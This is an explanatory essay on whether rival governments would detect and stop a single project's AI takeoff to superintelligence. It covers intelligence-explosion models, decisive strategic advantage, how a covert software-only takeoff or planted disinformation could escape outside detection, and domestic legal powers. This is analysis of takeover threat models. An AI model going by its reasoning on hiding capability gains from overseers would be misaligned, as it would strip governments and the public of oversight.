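# Would Rival States Intervene Against a Unilateral AI Takeoff?

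## The argument and its premises

In a unilateral AI takeoff, one company, project or state would go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) while the others lagged behind. Some writers fear that whoever did this could then gain power over everyone else. A common reply is that other governments have spies, money and in some cases nuclear weapons, and would stop the project before it got that far.

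Suppose that a laboratory in California finds that its newest AI can do most of the work of its own research staff. The laboratory sets thousands of copies to work on the next model, which turns out to be better at AI research than the last one, and progress that used to take a year now takes a month or two. Intelligence officers in a rival capital, say Beijing, learn some of this from an informant and guess the rest. Their government has roughly three choices. It can let the laboratory carry on, seek an agreement on how to build and use the technology, or try coercion through sanctions, sabotage, missiles or nuclear threats. The government may lose its chance to act if it waits until it is certain, but acting sooner risks starting a war with a nuclear power over a false alarm.

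### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The laboratory in the example has something close to it and may have started an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that rapid progress feeds on itself. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years. The speed matters here because governments need time to find out, argue and act. The leader is the state or project closest to superintelligence, and a rival is a state that stands to lose if the leader succeeds.

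Rivals fear that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. The leader might not use that advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik points out that the United States held a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to destroy the Soviet Union. He adds that AI would allow far better surveillance and control than anyone had in the 1940s, so a monopoly might last this time without drastic measures.

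Intervention covers any act by a state meant to stop, slow or take control of an AI project, from sanctions to military strikes. Strategists call an attack pre-emptive if the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike, and preventive if the attacker believes the balance of power will shift against it, so that fighting now is better than fighting later. Bombing a data centre because of what an AI trained there might later make possible would normally be preventive.

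Deterrence is a threat meant to keep another state from acting, for example from starting a training run. Compellence is a threat meant to make a state act or stop what it is doing, for example to shut down a run it has already started. Strategists usually think compellence is harder, because the target has to back down where others can see.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide it because an attacker struggles to find them all. A disarming first strike, which aims to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, has to be nearly perfect. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even if AI made a first strike 95% effective, the stakes would not change. A strike that effective against a force of 400 warheads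 would leave 20 of them.

### Where the dispute comes from

The mechanism comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

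Tomasik expresses the idea in two equations. While people do the research, the intelligence *I* of AI systems grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c, so its graph is a straight line. Once AI does the research, growth is proportional to the level already reached, dI/dt = kI, so intelligence grows exponentially, I = Ae^(kt). He cautions that if k is small, the exponential may take a very long time to overtake the straight line, and that the world economy's growth has contributed to its further growth throughout human history without exploding in Good's sense. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, also argues that the growth assumptions are implausible. If these critics are right, rivals may never face the choice in the example, or it may develop so slowly that they catch up in the meantime.

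Good's argument leaves open who would own the machine. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that question online in late 2008, and their exchange was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's team, which in the 1960s built the computer mouse and working hypertext as tools for making better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that this was because tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and because information leaks, so others copy whoever is ahead. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own mental architecture would be different, since a human competitor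 cannot install an improved cortex.

Most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument was about technology, but they also discussed how outsiders would react. Yudkowsky listed "trust-busting" among the things other thinkers expected to limit a winner. In trust-busting, competitors acting together, or some outside force, cap the winner's power, and their success depends on how well they monitor it and how fast they enforce the cap. Hanson thought much of the disagreement was about speed. As he understood Yudkowsky, an AI might go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, far faster than anyone else could react. He also said that announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded like "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". Yudkowsky objected that writing a program doesn't stab anyone in the throat. Hanson replied by comparing the situation to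 a human who shows that he intends to squash an ant but has badly underestimated what the ant can do back. If new AIs cannot easily take over, projects that announce a plan for one to do so could provoke a serious conflict.

That already outlines the reply, and guest contributors to the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate extended it to states. James Miller expected governments to pour trillions into "Manhattan Projects" once the prize was obvious. He told Hanson to ask what the mathematician John von Neumann, who had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union, would do. Carl Shulman assumed that a firm attempting its own intelligence explosion would have to gather money and hardware without drawing hostile attention, because a government might expropriate the firm.

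People who thought AI regulation was hopeless had pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. In response, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) set out how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an intelligence explosion would speed up the development of all other technology, including weapons, so a rival only a few months behind might be many technological generations behind. A gap that large would improve the leader's chances of safely disarming nuclear-armed rivals far more than any single new weapon would. A lead of a few months is also small by historical standards. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it.

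The same paper argues that states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact, but a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand the punishment. Rivals would therefore have to intervene before the violator became that strong, and nobody outside the project would know when that would happen.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In its fifth chapter, Bostrom thought that a government which understood the stakes would probably seize projects on its own soil, and that a powerful one might steal, conquer or destroy projects abroad. He nevertheless suggested that activists plan mainly for cases where governments get involved late, because individuals can achieve more in those cases. Tomasik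 quotes this advice and warns against confusing it with a forecast. People may have focused on unopposed takeoffs partly because they thought they could be more useful in those cases.

Tomasik had made his own forecast a little earlier, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He expected the US military to confiscate a leading private project eventually, unless the intelligence explosion was unexpected or the developers stayed underground or moved to a "safe haven" country. He thought even a safe haven might fail, because the international community might suppress the project as it suppresses terrorism abroad. This is an early statement that outsiders would intervene, though it is only one sentence in brackets and the host he had in mind was not a nuclear superpower.

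The same essay contains some evidence for the opposite instinct, which is to outrun a foreign project rather than stop it. When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, their consensus was that the US government would not block AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. One conversation proves little, but it shows that people can take the danger seriously without thinking first of stopping the other side.

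Since then, the security establishment has taken up the dispute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, examines, among other things, whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all.

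### Four premises

The claim that rivals would stop a unilateral takeoff needs four things to be true:

1. Rivals notice in time.
2. They judge the threat grave enough to act.
3. Fear of retaliation does not stop them.
4. Their action works.

Whether a rival would notice a takeoff depends mostly on its speed and secrecy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the case that China would notice an American one. Automated research would scale up over months or years, and China would probably see the trend before it was too late. A sudden jump, perhaps from a large algorithmic breakthrough, could prevent this, but it would be surprising given how steady progress has been. If takeoff is too fast, China may be blindsided, but if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and China has less to stop.

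A government may notice a rival's AI takeoff without feeling threatened by it. Its officials may see a commercial product, believe that the rival will use its power mildly, or trust their own weapons to keep them safe regardless. IAPS lists the last of these as a reason for doubt, on the grounds that even superintelligence may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

Both states' nuclear weapons therefore affect whether the rival attacks. The leader's arsenal makes an attack on its laboratories dangerous. The rival's arsenal makes the leader less willing to retaliate, which should embolden the rival, but it also protects the rival if the takeoff succeeds, which gives it less reason to attack. The motive is strongest if the rival's government believes that superintelligence could take its arsenal away. States may not weigh these factors calmly. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and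 nuclear war* lists private information, irrational decisions and national pride among the factors that could push states into war during a takeoff.

Whether intervention works depends on what it has to achieve. An attack that delays the leader by six months ends its lead over a rival three months behind. But it also puts that rival three months ahead, which may lead to a unilateral takeoff by the rival instead. Intervention can also succeed without destroying anything. In one scenario in *outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nuclear states discover that one of them is running a secret project and demand concessions. Under major threats, that state gives in and joins a multinational project instead. Superintelligence still arrives, but no single state owns it.

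### Opposed is not the same as stopped

The argument holds only if all four premises are true, which can be unlikely even when each premise is fairly likely. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation, and each is conditional on the premises before it.

| Premise | Chance | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| The rival notices in time | 0.8 | 80% |
| It judges the threat grave enough | 0.6 | 48% |
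| Fear of retaliation does not stop it | 0.4 | 19.2% |
| Its action works | 0.5 | 9.6% |

On these numbers, out of a hundred takeoffs, a rival misses 20, sees 32 but does not think them worth a fight, and wants to stop another 29 but is too afraid. It acts against the remaining 19 and stops about 10. So the claim that "other states would never just let it happen" could be wrong about four times out of five.

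The gap between opposing a takeoff and stopping it widens for milder measures. If the rival considers only sanctions, which carry little risk of war, the chance that fear does not stop it might be 0.9 and the chance that sanctions work 0.1. With the other two figures unchanged, the rival acts in 43% of cases and succeeds in 4%. Any estimate of the real chances must therefore start by specifying the type of intervention, because the measures governments are most willing to take may be the least effective.

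The 10% from the multiplication also leaves out deterrence. A leader who expects sabotage may slow down, share the technology or never start, and then no rival has to act. Such cases would still support the general idea that other states are a check on a takeoff.

More than one state would have reason to worry, which raises the overall probabilities. If three rivals each face the chances in the table and decide independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one acts and a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. With ten rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

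But the rivals would not decide independently. A laboratory that hides its progress well hides it from all of them, and allies share intelligence, including bad intelligence. Each government may also hope that another will strike and take the retaliation, so having more rivals can make any one of them less willing to act. But a coalition can impose sanctions that no member could enforce alone, and a first attack may bring others in or give the leader time to disperse its computers. If three rivals either all notice the threat and take it seriously or all fail to, and only whether each then acts and succeeds is independent, the chance that someone acts falls from 47% to 38%, and the chance that someone succeeds falls from 26% to 23%. With ten rivals, the chance of success falls further, from 64% to 43%. Adding more rivals can never push it past 48%, because in the other 52% of cases no government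 notices the threat and takes it seriously.

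## Would rivals notice an intelligence explosion in time?

A large AI project is hard to hide completely. Its owner has to buy chips from a handful of suppliers, contract for electricity, put up buildings that commercial satellites can photograph, and recruit people who talk to their former colleagues. Once the owner sells a product, anyone can test it, and investors and the press soon learn the revenue figures. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, first among operating AI data centres, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Foreign governments can learn that such a site exists without spying.

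Learning what the computers are doing is much harder. The same chips can answer customers' questions, run experiments or train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An analyst who knew a site's exact power consumption would still struggle to tell these uses apart. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, since they may amount to a few files of code. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own researchers never appears on the market, and only insiders know how much of the research AI does.

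Public rankings give rivals some idea of who is ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. On the usual chess-style scale, the 54-point gap between the first two means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. The visible gap between American and Chinese models was therefore small, but the ratings cover only released models, so a laboratory that stopped releasing its best ones would look to outsiders as if it had stalled.

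### Why software alone is the hardest case

How much outsiders could see depends on which part of AI development feeds back on itself. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI can write better software for AI, design better chips, or run the factories that make chips. They expect AI to take over the work in that order, because software research is entirely virtual and laboratories already hold the data on how their staff do it, whereas chip factories would need advanced robots. An explosion might need only the first loop, the first two, or all three.

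The chances in this table are their rough guesses at whether progress would keep accelerating, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The last column is an inference from their account.

| What feeds back | Longest delay | Chance of acceleration | Countries involved | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | Probably the United States alone | Little beyond the existing data centres |
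| Software and chip design | Making a stock of new chips, many months | 75% | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | New chips, large orders, refitted factories |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Building chip factories, years | 90% | Also China, the Gulf states and many others | Mines, power stations and factories |

In the second and third cases, foreign companies would be doing part of the work, so the leader could hardly keep the takeoff secret from their governments. In a software explosion, the laboratory would already have everything it needed, so it would order no new chips and would not have to use more electricity. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reached physical limits. If capabilities kept responding to efficiency as they have in recent years, that gain would equal about four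 jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They also think this kind of explosion is the most likely to leave power with one country or even one company, so rivals would have the most reason to fear the kind they would find hardest to detect.

Software might not get that far on existing chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. As an extreme case, they give the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used in training. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, C is still 100, because the smaller of the two is still 10. In that case, the leader would have to build more data centres to benefit from its own discoveries, and rivals could watch the construction. But researchers may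 have found algorithms that suit large scale simply because computing power was growing fast while they worked. A laboratory that couldn't get more chips might look for improvements that work at its existing scale.

### What the laboratories disclose

Much of what outsiders know about AI-led research comes from the laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how far it had automated its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering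 at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself and used Claude for much of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. Outsiders would need the records to repeat the analysis.

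Surveying the staff doesn't solve the problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it. A rival that waited for the index to reach full autonomy might therefore act too late.

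News of the index spread quickly. Campbell (2026) reported it on the American site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* at 22:30 Greenwich time on 17 September, and the Chinese report went online 49 minutes later. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing such figures and to bring in outside evaluators.

But rivals can't count on this continuing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It concludes that extreme scenarios of an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance and equally difficult to rule out. Testing the models that companies sell would not fill the gap, because public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding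 up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. But a laboratory would have to open its accounts to provide that figure, and a government could stop all publication overnight by classifying the project.

### Precedents from nuclear intelligence

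Stopping publication can give a project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Soviet agents supplied far more information. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. When President Truman told Stalin at Potsdam that July about a weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin showed little surprise.

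The United States did worse at tracking the Soviet bomb program. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable, almost four years too late. An American weather plane had already picked up radioactive debris from the test over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The United States learned of the test within weeks only because nuclear explosions scatter fallout, and a laboratory whose AI begins to improve itself gives off nothing comparable.

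India's 1998 nuclear tests surprised the United States even though American satellites were watching the site. In 1995, American analysts spotted test preparations in satellite photographs, American diplomats confronted the Indian government, and the test did not go ahead. The Indians learned from this what the satellites could show, so in 1998 their engineers worked mostly at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning. Washington found out about the 11 May tests from the Indian prime minister's announcement. India's ruling party had promised in its election manifesto to make the country a nuclear power. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, partly blamed an assumption that Indian leaders would think like Americans.

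In both failures the Americans knew that a weapons programme existed but misjudged when it would produce a test. That is discouraging, because a rival facing a takeoff will usually know that the laboratory exists and need to judge the timing. The Indian case also suggests that a government that acts on its intelligence may teach the other side how to hide.

In a recent example from AI, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 (Arnold 2025, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*). R1 had cost considerably less than leading American models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. DeepSeek had released a preview two months earlier, so the officials could have anticipated R1 without spying.

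Arnold, a political scientist, thinks it is currently easier for China to detect an American takeoff than for the United States to detect a Chinese one. Security at American laboratories is lax, and the Chinese state has far more freedom to watch people on its own territory. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which lets Americans study them directly. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, also thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work. A state that can steal a laboratory's models can probably also find out roughly what they do. China would therefore be more likely to learn early of an American takeoff in 2026 than the United States would be to learn early of a Chinese one, unless the American government secured the project first.

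### Missed signs and false alarms

Arnold's article criticises MAIM, the proposed regime of deterrence by sabotage, but his reasoning applies to any government that hopes to intervene. He argues that the signs it would watch most closely (chips, computing power and data centres) are unreliable guides to progress, since a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way to learn from less data. Many laboratories are working on AI, some across several sites, and one might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone abroad clearly understood what was happening. The leader could also plant false information to appear further behind than it is. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to copy it, which may raise tensions further.

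A government can therefore miss a takeoff or see one that isn't happening. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and activate their sabotage plans, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. A government that believes missing a takeoff would be catastrophic will act on weaker evidence, which makes false alarms more likely. A rival that knows this may strike first.

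False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any given year there is a 2% chance that a rival is in a real takeoff. Suppose also that an intelligence service would spot 80% of real takeoffs but raise the alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over a thousand years, it would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only one alarm in seven would be right. A careful government would respond to an alarm by looking for more evidence, which takes time it may not have.

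*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect both errors. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, R = χa/σ, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of each improvement grows from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1 and dies away if R is below 1.

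Little changes when R first passes 1. At R = 1.05, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 5% per development cycle, or 22% over four cycles, which outsiders could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. A company can also speed up sharply by spending more on staff and computers while R stays below 1, so in Burtsev's model the speed of progress alone can't show whether a takeoff has begun. An observer would have to estimate *a*, χ and σ over several generations of models, and most of the necessary data is inside the laboratories. Even a well-placed spy might be misled, because laboratories that learn from one another can raise R above 1 for the whole field while each laboratory's own R stays below 1.

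### The ambiguous years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the Perry World House and RAND collection, sees this uncertainty as the main danger. She argues that the riskiest time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Nuclear states could count missiles, but outsiders find it hard to assess the data, private code and computing clusters behind progress in AI. A government that can't tell whether a rival's project is defensive will assume the worst and may decide to strike before it falls behind. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

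Kreps concludes that a faster race might be safer, provided that others can follow its progress. A faster race would shorten the ambiguous period, and AGI could then help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade. She assumes that key governments can see test results, the scale of training and similar signs. She concedes that this openness is difficult to arrange, since a state that discloses its progress may end up at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own.

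Brundage disagrees about speed, arguing that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and that the pace and complexity of change will make international crises likely. Kreps's argument is weakest on warning, however, because it assumes openness. She suggests verification by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, which would work best on a takeoff that needs new hardware. In a secret software explosion, speed would shorten the ambiguous period but also leave rivals less time to find out what was happening. The benefits Kreps describes also depend on several states having AGI, or at least sharing its forecasts, which is the opposite of a unilateral takeoff.

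### The warning window

Rivals therefore need to notice a takeoff while they can still act. The warning window runs from when outsiders can recognize a takeoff to when they can no longer stop it. If the first unmistakable sign is a weapon nobody can resist, there is no window.

A faster intelligence explosion gives rivals less time to notice it and widens the leader's advantage. For example, two laboratories might progress at the same pace, with one four months ahead. Once the leader's AI can do most of the research, that research runs ten times faster. The second laboratory reaches the same point four months later, but by then the leader has made 40 months of progress at the old pace, so a lead that hardly mattered has grown from four months of work to 40.

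To see how this affects the time rivals have to intervene, suppose outsiders can recognize the takeoff once it has produced 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace, and can no longer stop it after 60 months' worth. Both thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Speed of research | What a four-month lead becomes, in months of progress at the old pace | Warning window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 8 | 20 months |
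| 5 times | 20 | 8 months |
| 10 times | 40 | 4 months |
| 40 times | 160 | 1 month |

Each doubling of the takeoff's speed doubles the lead and halves the time a rival has to act. In that time, the rival's officials must confirm what they have seen, agree on a response and carry it out, and some measures take much longer than others to work.

The table assumes a constant speed, so it overstates the rival's chances if research keeps accelerating. Suppose that the first 20 months' worth of progress takes four months, the next 20 takes two months and the last 20 takes one. The takeoff becomes recognizable after four months, just as it would at a constant five times the old pace, but the rival then has three months left instead of eight.

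Davidson and colleagues think a jump to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. In the scenario they call rapid, a large software explosion takes months. They think progress could conceivably reach a hundred times its recent speed eventually, although physical limits or human obstacles might prevent it.

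In a companion paper from Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. On the thresholds in the table, progress at three times the old pace would leave a warning window of about 13 months, and progress at ten times the old pace would leave about four months. One of them later agreed with a reader that the model had understated the uncertainty about how far software can improve, and that very dramatic explosions deserved more weight.

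Those estimates assume that AI has already taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough today for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI gets better, and how much better AI gets when algorithms improve. Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1. They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

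The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still in doubt whether AI benefited engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the product may be lower still. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

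But this is an average, and AI probably contributes more with each generation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that even very clever researchers need computing power for experiments, that the easy improvements may soon run out, and that much apparent algorithmic progress may be progress in data. They found no public figures for the share of research budgets that laboratories spend on running AI researchers, which is among the first things a foreign intelligence service would want to know.

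They also think AI may accelerate at narrow, easily checked tasks, such as coding, mathematics and tuning algorithms, before it does at broader ones. That could look like the start of a takeoff to a nervous rival, even if the leader gained little power from it.

If the feedback stays weak, rivals will have more time to notice a takeoff but usually less reason to stop it. At twice the old pace, they have 20 months of warning in the example above, and a four-month lead is worth only eight months of progress at the old pace, which they might make up by copying or stealing. At 40 times the old pace, the lead is overwhelming, but rival governments have only a month to confirm the danger and act. Rivals are most likely to both see the threat and have time to respond at perhaps five to ten times the old pace.

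A slow takeoff can still produce a large lead if the leader starts well ahead, for instance because its rivals can't buy enough chips. A leader that started two years ahead and then doubled its pace of research would be 48 months' worth of progress ahead after another two years. By the threshold used above, its rivals could have recognized the takeoff after ten months, 14 months before the lead reached that size.

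## What the developer's own government could do

A foreign rival may have only months to confirm that a takeoff has begun and respond. The laboratory's own government can intervene much more easily, because it can demand the laboratory's records, question its staff under oath, send in police and have the electricity cut off. A small group that hoped to keep superintelligence for itself would have to prevent its own government from stopping it before any foreign government mattered.

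### Powers in the United States

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies fill government orders before anyone else's. In a takeoff, he might use it to claim a laboratory's computers for government work. The act also allows loans and purchase commitments that encourage companies to make critical goods, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Congress has extended the act beyond defence to natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. In October 2026, President Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel production. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how presidents of both parties have subsidized favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence, and a definition that loose would easily cover AI.

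Trump said in September 2026 that the Defense Production Act and other laws already let him rein in dangerous AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested such tools against frontier models, the most capable AI of the day. The act was also due to expire that December, and it is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. President Biden had used it in 2023 to make companies report their largest training runs and safety test results, information that a foreign government would have to steal, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

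Export law is better for stopping a developer's work. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and showing the technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens, so an export order can disrupt work inside the laboratory.

The government would need a contract with a private AI laboratory, or a new law, before it could classify the laboratory's work. The executive order on official secrets lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A 1954 law makes nuclear weapons data secret whoever discovers them, but no such law covers AI.

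The government could also try to seize the laboratory. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and almost eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. In a fast takeoff, eight weeks of control could decide the outcome before the judges ruled. Congress could authorize a seizure in advance, though the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

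### Powers in China

The Chinese state faces fewer legal obstacles. A 2017 law requires every organization to assist state intelligence work, the Communist Party has branches inside large companies, and courts don't restrain the leadership the way American courts can restrain a president. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

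China's authorities have also shown they will act against the country's most powerful businessmen. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech, after which he stayed out of public view for almost three months.

Despite these powers, Beijing may not watch every experiment. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require some companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, but exempt research that stays inside the company. Beijing also needs its entrepreneurs. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and the founder of DeepSeek to a meeting with business leaders, where he encouraged private companies to invest. Still, a Chinese laboratory that tried to hide a takeoff from its own government would take a greater risk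 than an American one would.

### The case for a government project

The best-known argument that the state would absorb a leading project comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter "The Project", he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to ignore the technology until its power became obvious, then move quickly, as they did with Covid in 2020. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, because it would be a decisive military technology that needs a proper chain of command, and because Chinese spies could easily steal it from a private company.

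Aschenbrenner thought the government could enlist the laboratories without buying them. He expected a relationship more like the Pentagon's with aircraft makers such as Lockheed Martin, in which companies agree, more or less voluntarily, to work on a national project. The Manhattan Project worked partly this way. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under a government contract that paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

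But in 1942 the government already employed or funded many of the physicists it needed. In 2026 companies employ the leading AI researchers and own the models and most of the computers. If officials took over a laboratory, its best staff might resign. Officials may also see no reason to take over a company that already does what they want.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. He pointed out that the two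 threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

Using the act would have been a step towards absorbing Anthropic, but the Pentagon chose to expel the company instead. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

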